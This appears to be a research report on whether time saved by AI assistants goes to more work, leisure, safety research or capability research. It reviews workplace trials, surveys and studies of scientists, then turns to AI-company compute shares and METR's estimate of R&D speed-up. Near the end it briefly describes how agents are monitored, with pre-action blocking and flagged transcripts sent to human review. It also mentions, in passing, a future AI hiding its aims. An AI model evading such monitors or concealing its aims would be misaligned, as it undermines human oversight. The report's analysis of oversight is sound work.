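*Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) reports a six-month randomised trial of Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant built into Microsoft's email, meeting and word-processing programs. The trial covered 7,137 workers at 66 large companies between September 2023 and October 2024, and half the workers received the assistant. Microsoft's software recorded how long people spent in each program, so the results do not depend on workers' memories. Three of the four researchers work at Microsoft.

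Workers who were randomly assigned a licence for the assistant spent 1.3 fewer hours a week on email than those who were not. This is the intent-to-treat estimate, which includes people who were offered the assistant but rarely opened it. Random assignment makes this comparison fairer than one between users and non-users, since people who choose to use an assistant may differ from people who don't.

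Dillon and colleagues also estimate that regular users, who used Copilot in at least half of the weeks, saved 3.6 hours a week, or 31 percent of the 11.7 hours that workers had spent on email. They in effect divide the 1.3-hour saving by the increase in regular use that the licences caused. Their figures imply an increase of about 36 percentage points, and 1.29 ÷ 0.36 gives 3.6. This method attributes the whole saving to regular users, so 3.6 hours is too high if occasional users also saved time.

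The way the software measured email time may also inflate the figure. It counted short gaps between emails as part of the same session, so a worker who answers the same messages in fewer sittings appears to spend less time on them. Regular users did group their email this way. *Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025), an earlier report on the trial, covered 56 companies and counted only time spent reading emails. On that measure, users saved about half an hour a week.

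Regular users gained about four hours a week of uninterrupted time, in blocks of at least half an hour without email during the working day. They also spent 50 minutes less on email outside working hours, the clearest sign of extra free time in the trial. Their time in meetings, time in Word and number of completed documents did not change significantly. Microsoft's records do not show whether people worked or rested during the uninterrupted blocks.

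Dillon and colleagues offer two explanations for why email time fell and meeting time did not. First, most people have only so many messages to answer, so answering them faster saves time. But if an assistant makes meetings more useful, a team may move more of its work into meetings, which uses up the time saved. Second, workers can change how they handle their own email, but shortening a meeting requires colleagues to agree, and the median worker had only one close colleague with a licence.

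The trial supports the second explanation somewhat better. The kinds of meetings people attended barely changed, but workers with a licence were slightly more likely to arrive late or leave early, which they could do on their own. Workers with more licence-holders among their close colleagues did not change their habits significantly more, though even in that group only 37 percent of close colleagues had one. The employer also mattered a lot. Workers with a licence used Copilot in 6 percent of weeks on average at one company and 75 percent at another.

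### Surveys and records of working hours

The Copilot trial did not measure total working time, but *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) links a late-2024 survey of about 25,000 Danish workers to government records of their hours and pay. The workers came from 11 occupations where chatbots are especially useful, including software development, accounting and teaching. Two years after ChatGPT's launch, chatbot users' hours and earnings had changed no more than those of similar non-users. The estimates are precise enough to rule out an average effect above 2 percent.

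Users reported saving about 3 percent of their working hours, or a little over an hour in a 40-hour week. If they had all cut their hours by that much, the drop would probably have appeared in the records. Among users who saved any time, 85 percent said they spent some of it on other tasks and 29 percent on more of the same task. Only 7 percent said they took more breaks and 6 percent more leisure. Workers could give several answers, so these figures show how many people used their time in each way, not how many hours they spent.

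Software developers, the group closest to AI researchers, reported saving more time, 5.6 percent of their hours. Of those who saved time, 84 percent used it for other tasks and 37 percent did more of the same tasks. About 8 percent took more breaks, and a similar share took more leisure.

Suh and Oh (2026), in *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time*, find a larger role for leisure, in the form of rest at work. They surveyed 5,512 Korean workers in May and June 2025 and asked how many hours they worked, excluding breaks and idle time. People who had used generative AI in the past week said it cut their working time by 3.8 percent. The share of their time at work spent on leisure rose by 1.3 percentage points. Workers who saved more time did not report larger gains in output (the correlation was 0.008).

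Suh and Oh conclude that workers take the gains mainly as leisure on the job, but their figures support this only partly. If workers had rested for all the time they saved, the leisure share would probably have risen by about 3 points. The near-zero correlation does not show that output stayed flat either, because some people may use AI to produce more in the same hours while others save time and produce the same amount as before.

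Jiang, Park and colleagues (2025), in *AI and the Extended Workday*, find that people in occupations more exposed to AI work longer hours. They use American time diaries, in which people list everything they did the previous day, and rank occupations by exposure, meaning how much generative AI could help with their tasks. Between 2022 and 2023, weekly work in an occupation at the 75th percentile of exposure rose by 3.75 hours relative to one at the 25th percentile, and leisure fell by 3.85 hours. For 2004 to 2023, they use a different measure of exposure, based on AI patents, and find a difference in work of 2.25 hours, or about half that after adjusting for lasting differences between occupations.

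| Study | Comparison | Working time | Leisure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humlum and Vestergaard, Denmark | chatbot users and non-users | no average change above 2% | under 10% of those who save time report more |
| Suh and Oh, Korea | users' work with and without AI, as they report it | 3.8% less | up 1.3 points as a share of time at work |
| Jiang and colleagues, United States, 2022–23 | more and less exposed occupations | 3.75 hours a week more | 3.85 hours a week less |

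The studies disagree partly because they count different things. If an office worker finishes a report early and rests at the desk, working time falls in the Korean survey but probably not in the Danish records, so both results could be right. American diaries also include work done at home in the evening, which official records can miss.

The studies also compare different groups. If chatbots lead employers to expect more from everyone in an occupation, Danish users and non-users will both work longer, and comparing them will show no effect. Jiang and colleagues compare whole occupations, so they could detect such a change. But they measure exposure to AI rather than use, so anything else that lengthened hours in office jobs in 2023, such as a change in remote work, could look like an effect of AI. A rise of 3.75 hours is more than a tenth of average working time, which seems too large for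 the first year of a tool that many workers had not yet tried.

Bargaining power may explain some of the remaining difference. Jiang and colleagues find that hours rise most where workers have little bargaining power, and where companies face so much competition that most of the gain goes to customers. Collective agreements cover about 81 percent of Danish workers, which may make it easier for them to refuse extra hours. Huberman and Minns also find a link between unions and shorter hours after 1970.

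AI companies compete hard for customers, but it is unclear whether the American result applies to them. The main analysis leaves out the technology sector, and hours rose after ChatGPT only in occupations where people were not already working long weeks. AI researchers who already work long weeks may have few hours left to add.

### From one task to another

Total hours can stay the same while the work changes. About 17 percent of Danish chatbot users whose employers promoted the tools had taken on new tasks because of them. Humlum and Vestergaard find that about 42 percent of the new AI-related tasks involved producing content and 35 percent involved checking AI output or making sure its use followed the rules. Most of the rest involved fitting AI into the workplace. Even among teachers who had never used a chatbot at work, one in ten reported extra work because of chatbots, mostly from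 monitoring and responding to students' use of AI.

Chatbot users were also somewhat more likely than similar non-users to change occupation, especially to IT support and office work. Humlum and Vestergaard suggest that chatbots give newcomers expertise they would otherwise lack. In AI research, the same effect could help capability engineers move into safety research, or safety researchers move into capabilities work.

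*Generative AI and the Nature of Work* (2024), by Manuel Hoffmann and colleagues, studies developers of open-source software, which anyone can use and change. GitHub, a website that hosts such software, gave maintainers of the most popular projects free access to its AI coding assistant, GitHub Copilot. The paper compares developers just above and just below the cutoff for free access. Access raised coding's share of their activity by about 12 percent and cut project management's share by about 25 percent. Developers also did more of their work alone.

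Many open-source developers choose what to work on, so these results suggest how people use saved time when nobody assigns it. When the assistant made coding faster, developers devoted a larger share of their activity to coding. If AI researchers behave the same way, safety and capability researchers will each do more of their own kind of research.

*The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) cites a finding by Song and colleagues that open-source projects using an AI assistant received more contributions but also had more coordination to do. Total management work therefore may not fall even when individual developers do less of it.

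Aruna Ranganathan and Xingqi Maggie Ye saw something similar in an eight-month study of an American technology company with about 200 employees. *AI Doesn't Reduce Work—It Intensifies It* (2026) describes product managers and designers who began writing code with AI, which engineers then had to review and correct. Employees also sent prompts during lunch or in the evening and kept several tasks going at once, although the company had not told them to use AI. The study covers one company and has no comparison group, so it cannot show how common this is, but it suggests one way that hours could grow without a manager asking for more.

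Agents seem to shift people's work further towards supervision. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (2026), a study of how people use OpenAI's coding agent Codex, finds that heavy users increasingly assign tasks, review the results and coordinate several pieces of work at once. Much of the time agents save at an AI company could therefore go to reviewing the agents' work.

### Why reported savings mislead

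Most figures for time saved by AI are workers' own estimates, which can be badly wrong. In early 2025, METR ran a trial with experienced open-source developers and randomly decided, for each task, whether they could use AI (METR, 2026). *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (2026) summarises the results for the 16 developers and their 246 tasks. The developers estimated that AI had made them 20 percent more productive, but tasks took 19 percent longer when they could use it. The confidence interval runs from 2 to 39 percent longer, so the size of the slowdown is uncertain, but even the low end contradicts their estimate.

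*Evolving with AI* (2026) compares a survey of developers with logs from their programming software. More than half of respondents said AI had reduced the time they spent coding. But in the logs, AI users typed more over time, and the amount they typed grew faster than it did for non-users. Both findings can be true if AI users work faster, but they leave it unclear how much time AI freed.

Even workers with perfect memories could overstate their savings, because AI makes some tasks so quick that people do work they would otherwise have skipped. In a survey report, METR (2026) gives the example of a researcher who has AI build an interactive dashboard for some data. The dashboard matters little to the project, and without AI the researcher might never have built it. A researcher who compares the time it took with the far longer time it would have taken by hand will report a large saving,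 although the dashboard freed no time.

Suppose a researcher's usual 40 hours of work take 30 hours with AI, and the researcher spends the other 10 on extra tasks that would have taken 50 hours without AI. AI has freed 10 hours and made the usual work 1.33 times as fast. Counting the extra tasks raises the apparent saving to 50 hours and the apparent speed-up to 2.25 times, because the whole week's output would have taken 90 hours without AI.

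METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including engineers, academics and founders, between February and April 2026, and tried to separate AI's effect on the speed of their work from its effect on the work's value. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. Median estimates of the increase in value were lower, at 1.4 to 2 times depending on the question.

Even the estimates of value may be too high. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, gave the lowest estimates of any group. Seven respondents answered tenfold or more on at least two questions about value. METR could check public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain. Only about 2 percent of the people METR contacted by email took part, so enthusiasts may be overrepresented.

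Estimates of time saved have similar problems when they come from AI models instead of workers. In a separate analysis, METR (2026) used a language model to judge how long the work in seven staff members' coding-agent sessions would have taken without AI. METR warns that the result probably overstates the overall gain, partly because the transcripts leave out tasks that people do without AI. Epoch AI, a research group that estimated the effort behind the Codex software, adds that some of the code might have been too expensive to write without AI. The same doubts apply to surveys of staff at AI companies.

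### Why trials have become hard to run

METR began a second trial in August 2025, when many developers had started using coding agents. Ten developers from the first trial took about 18 percent less time on tasks with AI, and 47 new ones took about 4 percent less. Both confidence intervals include zero effect. In its February 2026 update, METR calls the data "only very weak evidence" for the size of any increase in speed since the first trial.

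The main difficulty was that many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, and METR had given them less reason to do so by cutting the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Some refused to take part. Among those who did take part, 30 to 50 percent said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to risk having to do them without AI. One developer avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would otherwise take 20. The trial therefore missed many of the people and tasks that gain most from AI, so it probably underestimates the speed-up.

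Agents also made time harder to measure. Developers often worked on something unrelated while an agent ran, and some had difficulty saying how long each task had taken. Developers who switch tasks this way use the freed time immediately, so there may be no obvious free hour to ask them about later. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) calls the trial method unreliable but still concludes that newer models speed up developers materially.

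METR is considering other designs, such as assigning each developer to work either with or without AI on every task. This would make recruitment harder, but it would be a better way to study freed time because researchers could track everything a developer does in a week, including after finishing a task early. A trial that only times single tasks cannot capture this.

Few published trials test agents. *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (2026), a study of programmers who use Claude Code, finds that the productivity studies it reviews all examined earlier code-completion or conversational tools. Studies of those tools are also hard to combine. In *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, Wittig and Mailach (2026) counted 187 measures of productivity and related outcomes in research on coding assistants, but a typical study used only five. They conclude that assistants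 can support productivity but that no simple answer holds in every setting.

### Who controls the freed time

Workers seem to decide how to use small amounts of freed time, while employers mostly decide how larger amounts are used. Copilot users could spend less of the evening on email, but they did not shorten their meetings. Suh and Oh suggest that salaried workers in Korea can rest for part of the time they save because their employers often fix how much they must produce. An employer who sees that the work takes less time can require more.

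Employers can also influence the choice through pay. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026) describes a trial that Alibaba, the Chinese online retailer, ran with 647 customer service workers in August 2024. Some supervised an AI agent on certain chats and handled the rest themselves. Alibaba paid workers by the number of chats, including those the agent handled, so they had a financial reason to fill any freed time with more chats. Bonuses tied to model performance could similarly lead AI researchers to spend freed time on capability research.

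If AI researchers spend the hour or two they save each week on their main work, as the open-source developers did, safety's share of effort will stay about the same. Larger shifts depend mostly on the company, even when many researchers would like to do more safety work.

None of these studies measured whether workers spent saved time on safety or capability work. In the Danish survey, a developer who saved time fixing bugs would report spending it on "other tasks" whether they then tested a model for deception or trained a larger one. Microsoft's records show how long someone worked on a document but not what the document was about. METR's trials recorded how long developers took on tasks they chose from their own open-source projects, but did not sort the tasks by purpose. To find out, a study of an AI company would have to classify each person's tasks as safety, capability or mixed before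 and after the company introduced a new assistant, and compare the results with those of a team that received it later.

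## What studies of scientists show about where research effort moves

Studies of office workers rarely record what the extra work is about. Studies of scientists are more informative, because every paper has a topic and economists can follow a person's topics from year to year. They can see whether scientists stay in their field when a tool makes part of their work easier, and whether others enter it. These studies do not separate safety from capability research, so they are only indirect evidence about AI companies.

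### The Kinect experiment

In November 2010 Microsoft launched Kinect, a $150 sensor that let people play Xbox games by moving their bodies. A week later a Spanish student released software that connected it to other devices, and researchers began to use the sensor. Until then, anyone who wanted a computer to follow moving objects had to write complicated programs to work out depth and movement from camera images. Kinect did much of this automatically.

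Furman and Teodoridis (2020), in *Automation, Research Technology, and Researchers' Trajectories*, treat the launch as a natural experiment, an outside event that changes some people's circumstances much as a trial would. Scientists did not expect the launch, so they could not have planned their projects around it. The data are papers in computer science and electrical engineering from four years before the launch to four years after.

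Furman and Teodoridis follow 12,549 researchers who had already published on motion sensing and 9,590 newcomers who first did so after the launch. They match each group with researchers who did not publish on motion sensing but had a similar earlier publication count, number of co-authors and range of topics. They subtract the change in the comparison group from the change in the group that used the technology. The established researchers' output, for example, rose from 1.18 papers a year to 1.25, while their comparison group's fell from 1.21 to 1.15. The gain was 9 percent after adjustment for career length and other differences.

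To measure topics, an algorithm sorted the papers' abstracts into about 50 subjects according to the words they used.

| Change relative to the comparison group | Established researchers | Newcomers | Newcomers' other papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers per year | +9% | +65% | +36% |
| Different topics per year | +5% | +43% | +21% |
| New co-authors per year | +5% | +59% | +30% |

The last column leaves out papers on motion sensing. Established researchers also broadened their range of topics a little, and those who had specialised most in motion sensing broadened theirs the most. One established researcher adapted computer vision methods to diagnose malaria and identify tumours. A newcomer who had previously studied sound used audio and video together to detect seizures in infants.

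Motion sensing still attracted new researchers after automation. Among authors new to the database, the share who published on it in their first year rose from 1.0 percent in 2010 to 2.5 percent in 2014.

The figures for newcomers are probably higher than they would be for a typical researcher. Furman and Teodoridis count someone as a newcomer only if they took up motion sensing after the launch, which favours people who were already expanding their work. Kinect was also heavily publicised and far cheaper than earlier 3D cameras, which cost $10,000 to $20,000, so automation may not explain the whole effect. The main analysis covers only people who published both before and after the launch, so it misses any specialists who gave up research.

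A free tool that automated a standard safety test would be fairly similar to Kinect. Judging by Kinect's effects, it would modestly speed up existing safety teams and bring in a larger number of outsiders, some of them from capability research. A general coding assistant, however, also makes capability research easier, so it gives outsiders no particular reason to move into safety.

### More productive scientists, narrower science

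A much larger study finds that AI narrows the range of topics scientists collectively study. In *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (2024), later published in *Nature*, Hao and colleagues examine 41.3 million natural science papers. They used a language model to identify research that relied on AI from papers' titles and abstracts. Scientists who did such research published 3.02 times as many papers as those who did not, received 4.84 times as many citations, and became project leaders 1.37 years earlier.

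To measure breadth, Hao and colleagues placed papers in a mathematical space where similar papers lie close together. AI papers covered about 4.6 percent less of this space than other papers. Papers that built on the same AI-based work also cited one another 22 percent less, as if many people were working on a popular problem separately. Hao and colleagues find that AI work moves towards the areas with the most data and conclude that it tends to automate established fields more than it opens new ones.

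Research as a whole can become less varied even if individual scientists become more versatile, as they did after Kinect. If a hundred specialists in different subjects all take up the same popular topic, each works on a wider range of topics, but their papers as a whole become more alike.

Research can also narrow without reducing the amount of work on neglected topics. Suppose 10 of every 100 papers are on a subject with little data. If AI triples total output and halves that subject's share, the number of papers on it rises from 10 out of 100 to 15 out of 300.

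The threefold difference in output does not measure how much AI raises a given scientist's output, because ambitious people in well-funded laboratories may both publish more and adopt AI sooner. Most of the papers also predate AI assistants that can write code or run experiments. *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026) points out that publication records do not reliably show when scientists use AI for everyday help, so a chemist who writes code with a chatbot may count as a non-user.

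That paper's findings about the direction of research are more encouraging. It finds that research using AI is more novel on average, both in what it studies and in how it combines existing knowledge, and has more impact. Novelty is particularly high where scientists adapt AI to their own field instead of importing a ready-made tool. Research can still crowd into the same areas when individual papers are novel, since many scientists can have the same new idea at once. The Nature study's proposed remedy is to build AI that helps scientists gather new kinds of data, according to the University of Chicago's *New research shows how AI tools are expanding individual capabilities*.

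### More papers for the same reviewers

Language models have made it easier to write papers, whether or not they help with the research itself. In *Scientific production in the era of large language models*, Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) analysed 2.1 million preprints, papers posted online before peer review. They used signs of AI writing in abstracts to infer which authors had adopted language models, then compared them with similar authors who had not, before and after adoption. Adopters' output rose by 23.7 to 89.3 percent, depending on field and background. The largest gains were among researchers with Asian names at Asian institutions, who probably save the most effort on writing in English.

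The timing makes this better evidence of an effect than a simple comparison of users and non-users. But a scientist may start using a language model when several finished projects need writing up, which would make the gain look larger than it is. The method also misses people who use AI only for coding or analysis.

Before language models, complex writing tended to go with better research. Kusumegi and colleagues find that in papers written with AI, it more often goes with weak content. Reviewers and editors used to be able to roughly judge quality from a quick read, but now they have to examine the methods. If output rises by 50% and each paper still needs three reviews, the same researchers have to write 50% more reviews, and each one may take longer.

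Aiken et al. (2026) argue that career rewards for speed and volume make AI attractive to researchers whatever it does to rigour. They cite a 2025 survey in which 58 percent of researchers worldwide used AI tools, up from 37 percent a year earlier, while only 22 percent of American respondents thought AI would improve the quality of their work.

AI might eventually do some of the reviewing too. AIChE's *LLMs Enable Scientists to Publish Faster, but Quality Is a Question* (2026) reports that Mathijs de Vaan, one of Kusumegi's co-authors, wants to test whether language models can identify the more rigorous papers. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) calls validating AI-generated ideas the biggest question for science funders and policymakers, and lists keeping peer review "afloat" as another problem.

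Kusumegi and colleagues found some evidence against narrowing. Scientists who adopt language models read and cite a wider range of earlier work, including more books and more recent, less-cited papers. This suggests that a language model can lead them beyond the best-known literature, though it doesn't show that they chose less crowded topics.

### What scientists did with seven hours a week

Google economists and their colleagues asked scientists how they used the time AI saved them, which published papers cannot show. In *AI in Science*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain and analysed 15 million interactions with Gemini, Google's AI model. About three-quarters of the scientists said AI saved them time, an average of 6.9 hours a week, according to DeepTech深科技's *MIT、谷歌发布重磅报告* (2026). Campus Technology's *AI's Productivity Gains in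 Science Tempered by Time Spent Validating Outputs* (2026) specifies that the average covers only people who reported a net saving. If the rest neither saved nor lost time, the average for all 637 would be about 5.2 hours.

DeepTech reports that respondents put most of the time they saved back into research. Just under 30 percent went to producing more research, about 20 percent to experiments and data collection, and about 20 percent to more difficult topics. Someone who saves 6.9 hours would spend roughly two hours on extra output and 1.4 hours on each of the other two uses. More than 80 percent of respondents said that their own or their laboratory's output had grown over the past three years.

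These figures resemble those from the Danish survey, in which few workers spent the saved time on leisure. The 20 percent for harder topics is encouraging for safety research because it suggests some scientists use the time for problems they had found too demanding. But nobody checked the estimates against records, and developers in METR's trial misjudged even whether AI made them faster or slower. The team also recruited respondents through online panels, which may over-represent frequent AI users, as Hall notes in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*.

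Scientists spend part of the time they save with AI checking its output. Among those who save time, 89 percent spend more than a tenth of the saved time on checking, and 46 percent spend more than a quarter, which would be at least 1.7 hours a week for someone with average savings. Codreanu told Gamble (2026), in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, that the size of this "verification tax" was one of the most surprising results. Scientists in health and the life sciences reported the highest share of time spent checking, because testing a prediction in those fields can mean running the experiment.

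OpenAI's research suggests the same. In *Science at the Frontier*, Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) classified more than half a million messages from 1,819 scientists who used ChatGPT and OpenAI's coding agent. On average, scientists followed about a third of their requests with another asking for the output to be explained, checked or revised, and did so more often when the task needed more expertise. According to 智东西's *科学家拿AI干什么？* (2026), nearly half of the 251 participants in a survey had difficulty checking the output, although participants estimated that AI made them about 1.9 times as efficient at the same quality.

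Automation created extra work in laboratories before chatbots arrived. Barbara Ribeiro and colleagues studied synthetic biology, where robots and digital tools were supposed to free scientists for more creative tasks. They found that new kinds of routine work appeared and old ones persisted, according to the University of Manchester's *How are everyday scientific practices influenced by automation and digitalization?*

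### Ideas waiting to be tested

About 44 percent of the scientists in the survey by Codreanu and colleagues said their main bottleneck had moved to a later stage of research over the past two years. When asked what limits them most, 24 percent named physical experiments and data collection, as did 30 percent of those in the physical sciences and engineering. About 41 percent had a larger backlog of untested hypotheses than before, and about 25 percent had a smaller one.

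DeepTech深科技 illustrates the problem with the example of a laboratory that comes up with 10 promising ideas a month and can test 8. If AI raises the number of ideas to 100 and testing capacity to 10, the laboratory gets only 25% more results, and 90 ideas a month go untested. A longer list is still useful if it contains better ideas and the scientists can recognise them. The survey did not assess the quality of the hypotheses, though Codreanu suspects that many are worth investigating.

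Choosing what to test therefore matters more than it did when ideas were scarce. *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (2026) argues that scientists should weigh how plausible an idea is, what resources a test would need, and how much the result would reduce uncertainty. An AI company with more ideas than it has chips to test has to make the same kind of choice, and if it also weighs expected revenue, it will put off many safety ideas to test capability ideas first.

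*Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) predicts that formal and theoretical subjects will speed up first, because a computer can verify a mathematical proof quickly, while a new drug has to be tested on patients in a clinical trial. Codreanu makes a similar distinction but notes that computational fields also run short of computing power, good data and benchmarks. In AI research, a project that can use an existing benchmark should therefore gain sooner from an assistant than one whose researchers must first work out what to measure.

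### The pull towards measurable questions

More than 60 percent of the surveyed scientists said AI had broadened their horizons and led them to more ambitious subjects. But nearly half said it encouraged them to choose incremental projects with plentiful data and clear measures of success, and fewer than 30 percent had become more willing to take on risky, unfamiliar problems. Codreanu suggests that AI widens scientists' view of what they could study by bringing together literature from several fields, but that when choosing projects, they are still drawn to those where AI helps them most.

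Usage records fit this explanation. In Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026), economists analysed about 207,000 research sessions. Scientists used Claude most for tasks it already did well and less for the problems they called hardest, according to Business Science Daily's *AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026). 新智元's *一周只上3天！Anthropic 35页报告* (2026) reports that computer scientists make up 4.3 percent of the world's researchers but accounted for 32.7 percent of the research sessions in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Computer scientists can hand more of their work to Claude Code because much of it is already code.

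AI may also influence the direction of research by suggesting questions. According to 智东西, 68 percent of the scientists in OpenAI's study used AI to explore or refine research ideas. They asked it to propose a question in about 23 percent of the messages about ideas, and in most of the others they brought their own problem or idea. If many scientists make similar requests to the same few models, they could receive similar suggestions, though the study did not test this.

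Within safety research, the same tendency would shift effort toward known faults that already have tests, such as the ten that Chen and colleagues gave their agents. An assistant saves less time for a researcher studying how a future system might hide its aims, because there is less data and no agreed test. Safety teams could then produce many more results while giving the hardest questions a smaller share of their attention.

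Capability research has many benchmarks and a steady supply of customer data, so the pull also favours capability over safety to the extent that safety problems lack clear measures of success. The evidence for the size of this shift is weak. The survey counts people who feel drawn to lower-risk projects but does not record how many hours they moved, and a 4.6 percent narrower spread of topics cannot be converted into a change in safety's share of effort.

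### Why AI research may differ

Most of the scientists in these studies could choose their own topics. Furman and Teodoridis cite this freedom as a reason automation may affect researchers differently from factory workers, who usually cannot decide to make something else. A researcher at an AI company is somewhere in between. After Kinect was released, an academic could start a project on infant seizures without asking a manager, while a researcher at an AI company might need a manager to move chips from another team before starting a new project.

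AI research also has different bottlenecks from biology, where backlogs depend much more on how fast experiments can go. An AI experiment needs no cells or patients, so slow laboratory work should cause fewer backlogs. Shortages of computing power or of people to check the results could still cause them.

Capability research also improves the AI assistant that researchers use, as in the models of self-improving AI. When a chemist uses AI to find a better catalyst, the AI does not get better at chemistry unless somebody trains it on the result. An AI company therefore has a reason that most sciences lack to put freed effort into capability research.

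Finally, scientists earn credit mainly by publishing, so a study of their papers can track what they work on. AI companies also reward staff for unpublished work, so even a complete record of published papers would miss much of the effort that moved within those companies.

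## What measurements inside AI companies and counts of the field show

Publication records miss most of what AI companies do, but Anthropic has released figures on some of its unpublished work. On 17 September 2026, days after its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on AI developers to slow down together, the company posted *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. The post covers how much of Anthropic's AI research is done by AI, how well the company oversees its agents, and how it divides its computing power. Safety research used about 6 percent of Anthropic's research compute in the week of 13 to 20 July 2026.

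### What the 6 percent counts

According to IT之家, Anthropic calls the estimate conservative because it excludes work that advances both safety and capability, as well as the compute for safety classifiers, which are models that screen requests and answers for dangerous content. Excluding the classifiers makes sense in a measure of research, since running a finished classifier is closer to operating a product than to doing research.

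The rule for classifying mixed work could change the estimate much more. If 10 percent of research compute went to projects that advance both safety and capability, safety's share would be 6 percent under Anthropic's rule and 16 percent under a rule that counted every mixed project as safety. Outsiders would need to know how much compute goes to mixed projects to tell how conservative the estimate is.

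The figure is also a share of Anthropic's research compute, not its total compute. If the company used half its compute to serve customers, safety research would take 3 percent of the total. Safety's share of staff could be higher than 6 percent, since safety experiments often need less compute.

### Two readings of the 12 percent

Anthropic gave a second figure for the same week, about 12 percent, but two news accounts disagree about what it measures. EconoTimes describes it as the share of research compute that went to AI-driven research, while IT之家 describes it as the share of AI-driven research that went to safety.

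The first reading seems more likely because EconoTimes also reports that Anthropic discussed limiting the share of compute available to AI research agents, and a company would need this number to set such a limit. On this reading, 12 of every 100 units of research compute went to AI-driven research and 6 went to safety, with an unknown overlap. If safety's share of AI-driven research were the same as its share of all the company's research, safety would get 0.7 of the 12 units. If half of all safety compute went to AI-driven projects, safety would get 3 of the 12, or 25 percent.

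On IT之家's reading, which is more favorable to safety, safety would take 12 percent of the compute in AI-driven research but only 6 percent overall. That would be unusually direct evidence that a larger share of AI research assistants' work goes to safety than in the rest of the company. The other 88 percent of the compute for AI-driven research would still go to something else.

The index that found Claude led 26 percent of research work in August counts tasks instead of compute, so it can't be compared directly with the 12 percent figure for AI-driven research. A task can take days of staff time and almost no compute, while a single large training run can occupy thousands of chips. For the index, Anthropic sampled about 15,000 model-development tasks from July's work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Claude then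 investigated how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model graded how automated it was.

The same method could help show where the gains go. If Anthropic labelled its 378 most detailed categories as safety, capability or mixed, it could report whether AI leads more of the safety tasks or more of the capability tasks.

### What one week cannot show

Safety's share of compute in a given week depends on what else the company is running. If safety experiments use 6 units every week, other research uses 64, and a large training run uses another 30, safety's share is 6 percent. In the week after the training run ends, the share rises to 8.6 percent, although the safety team has done nothing differently.

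A snapshot also gives safety's average share of all research effort, which doesn't show how much of the extra effort made possible by AI went to safety. If a company's research compute doubles in a year from 100 to 200 units and safety uses 12 units at the end, safety's share is 6 percent. That share is the same whether safety started with 2 units and received 10 percent of the new compute, or started with 12 and received none.

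A second compute figure, from February, when Claude led almost none of Anthropic's research work, would show whether safety's share rose or fell as Claude took on more of that work, though a new policy or a large training run could also have caused the change. According to Wheatley, Anthropic says it tracks compute because the allocation shows where developers focus their efforts and how this changes over time.

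As of early December 2026, Anthropic does not appear to have updated the figure, and no other large developer seems to have published a comparable one. Larsen and Dean's proposal includes a compute breakdown, but only as an illustration, and OpenAI's 2023 statement about compute for alignment research was a pledge rather than a measurement.

Comparing companies would require a shared definition and a way to check the numbers. Anthropic calls its own metrics prototypes and plans to let outside evaluators verify them. Lifland (2026) explains in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that auditors would have to establish that the chips they can see are doing what the company claims and that the company has no others. Westover and Sheffield add that companies may relabel their work if rules restrict capability research. The two would therefore rather count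 some harmless projects as capability research than miss real capability work.

Voluntary disclosure creates a milder version of this problem, because a company that wants to look careful has a reason to count borderline projects as safety work. Anthropic excluded mixed work, which goes against that incentive and makes the 6 percent somewhat more credible as a minimum.

### Who checks the agents

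Anthropic's oversight figures give some idea of how much human time goes into watching agents. The company analysed more than a billion decisions that its agents made in August 2026. A monitoring system that checks actions before the agents carry them out blocked about one in 47,000, or about 21,000 per billion decisions.

Another system examines what agents have already done. IT之家 reports that the system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further inspection and sends the 50 or so highest-priority ones to human reviewers. The reviewers therefore see about one in 2,000 flagged transcripts.

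AI seems to do nearly all of this checking, so the monitoring probably takes little of the time that agents save. The figures exclude the ordinary reviewing engineers do when an agent hands them code or results, which could take far longer. They also don't show whether 50 transcripts a week is enough, which depends on how often the automated monitors miss something serious or rank it too low.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

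The best outside evidence on how much AI speeds up a leading company's research comes from METR's assessment of Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic supplied free tokens, which METR mostly used to analyse the data.

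METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks around twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

The estimate relies heavily on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, the company's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval covers only the uncertainty within METR's main analysis. The range across different analyses is wider, from 1.1 to 2.9.

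The estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. METR says the estimates may differ because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would make its later improvement look faster than it was, or because Anthropic tunes its models less closely to benchmarks than its competitors do.

The newer unreleased models in METR's data make it hard to argue that progress jumped once, with the Mythos model, and otherwise continued at its old rate. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that one could still argue this from public models alone. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their own successors.) The unreleased models also raised the estimate from about 1.7, the figure in an earlier Anthropic document, to 1.9.

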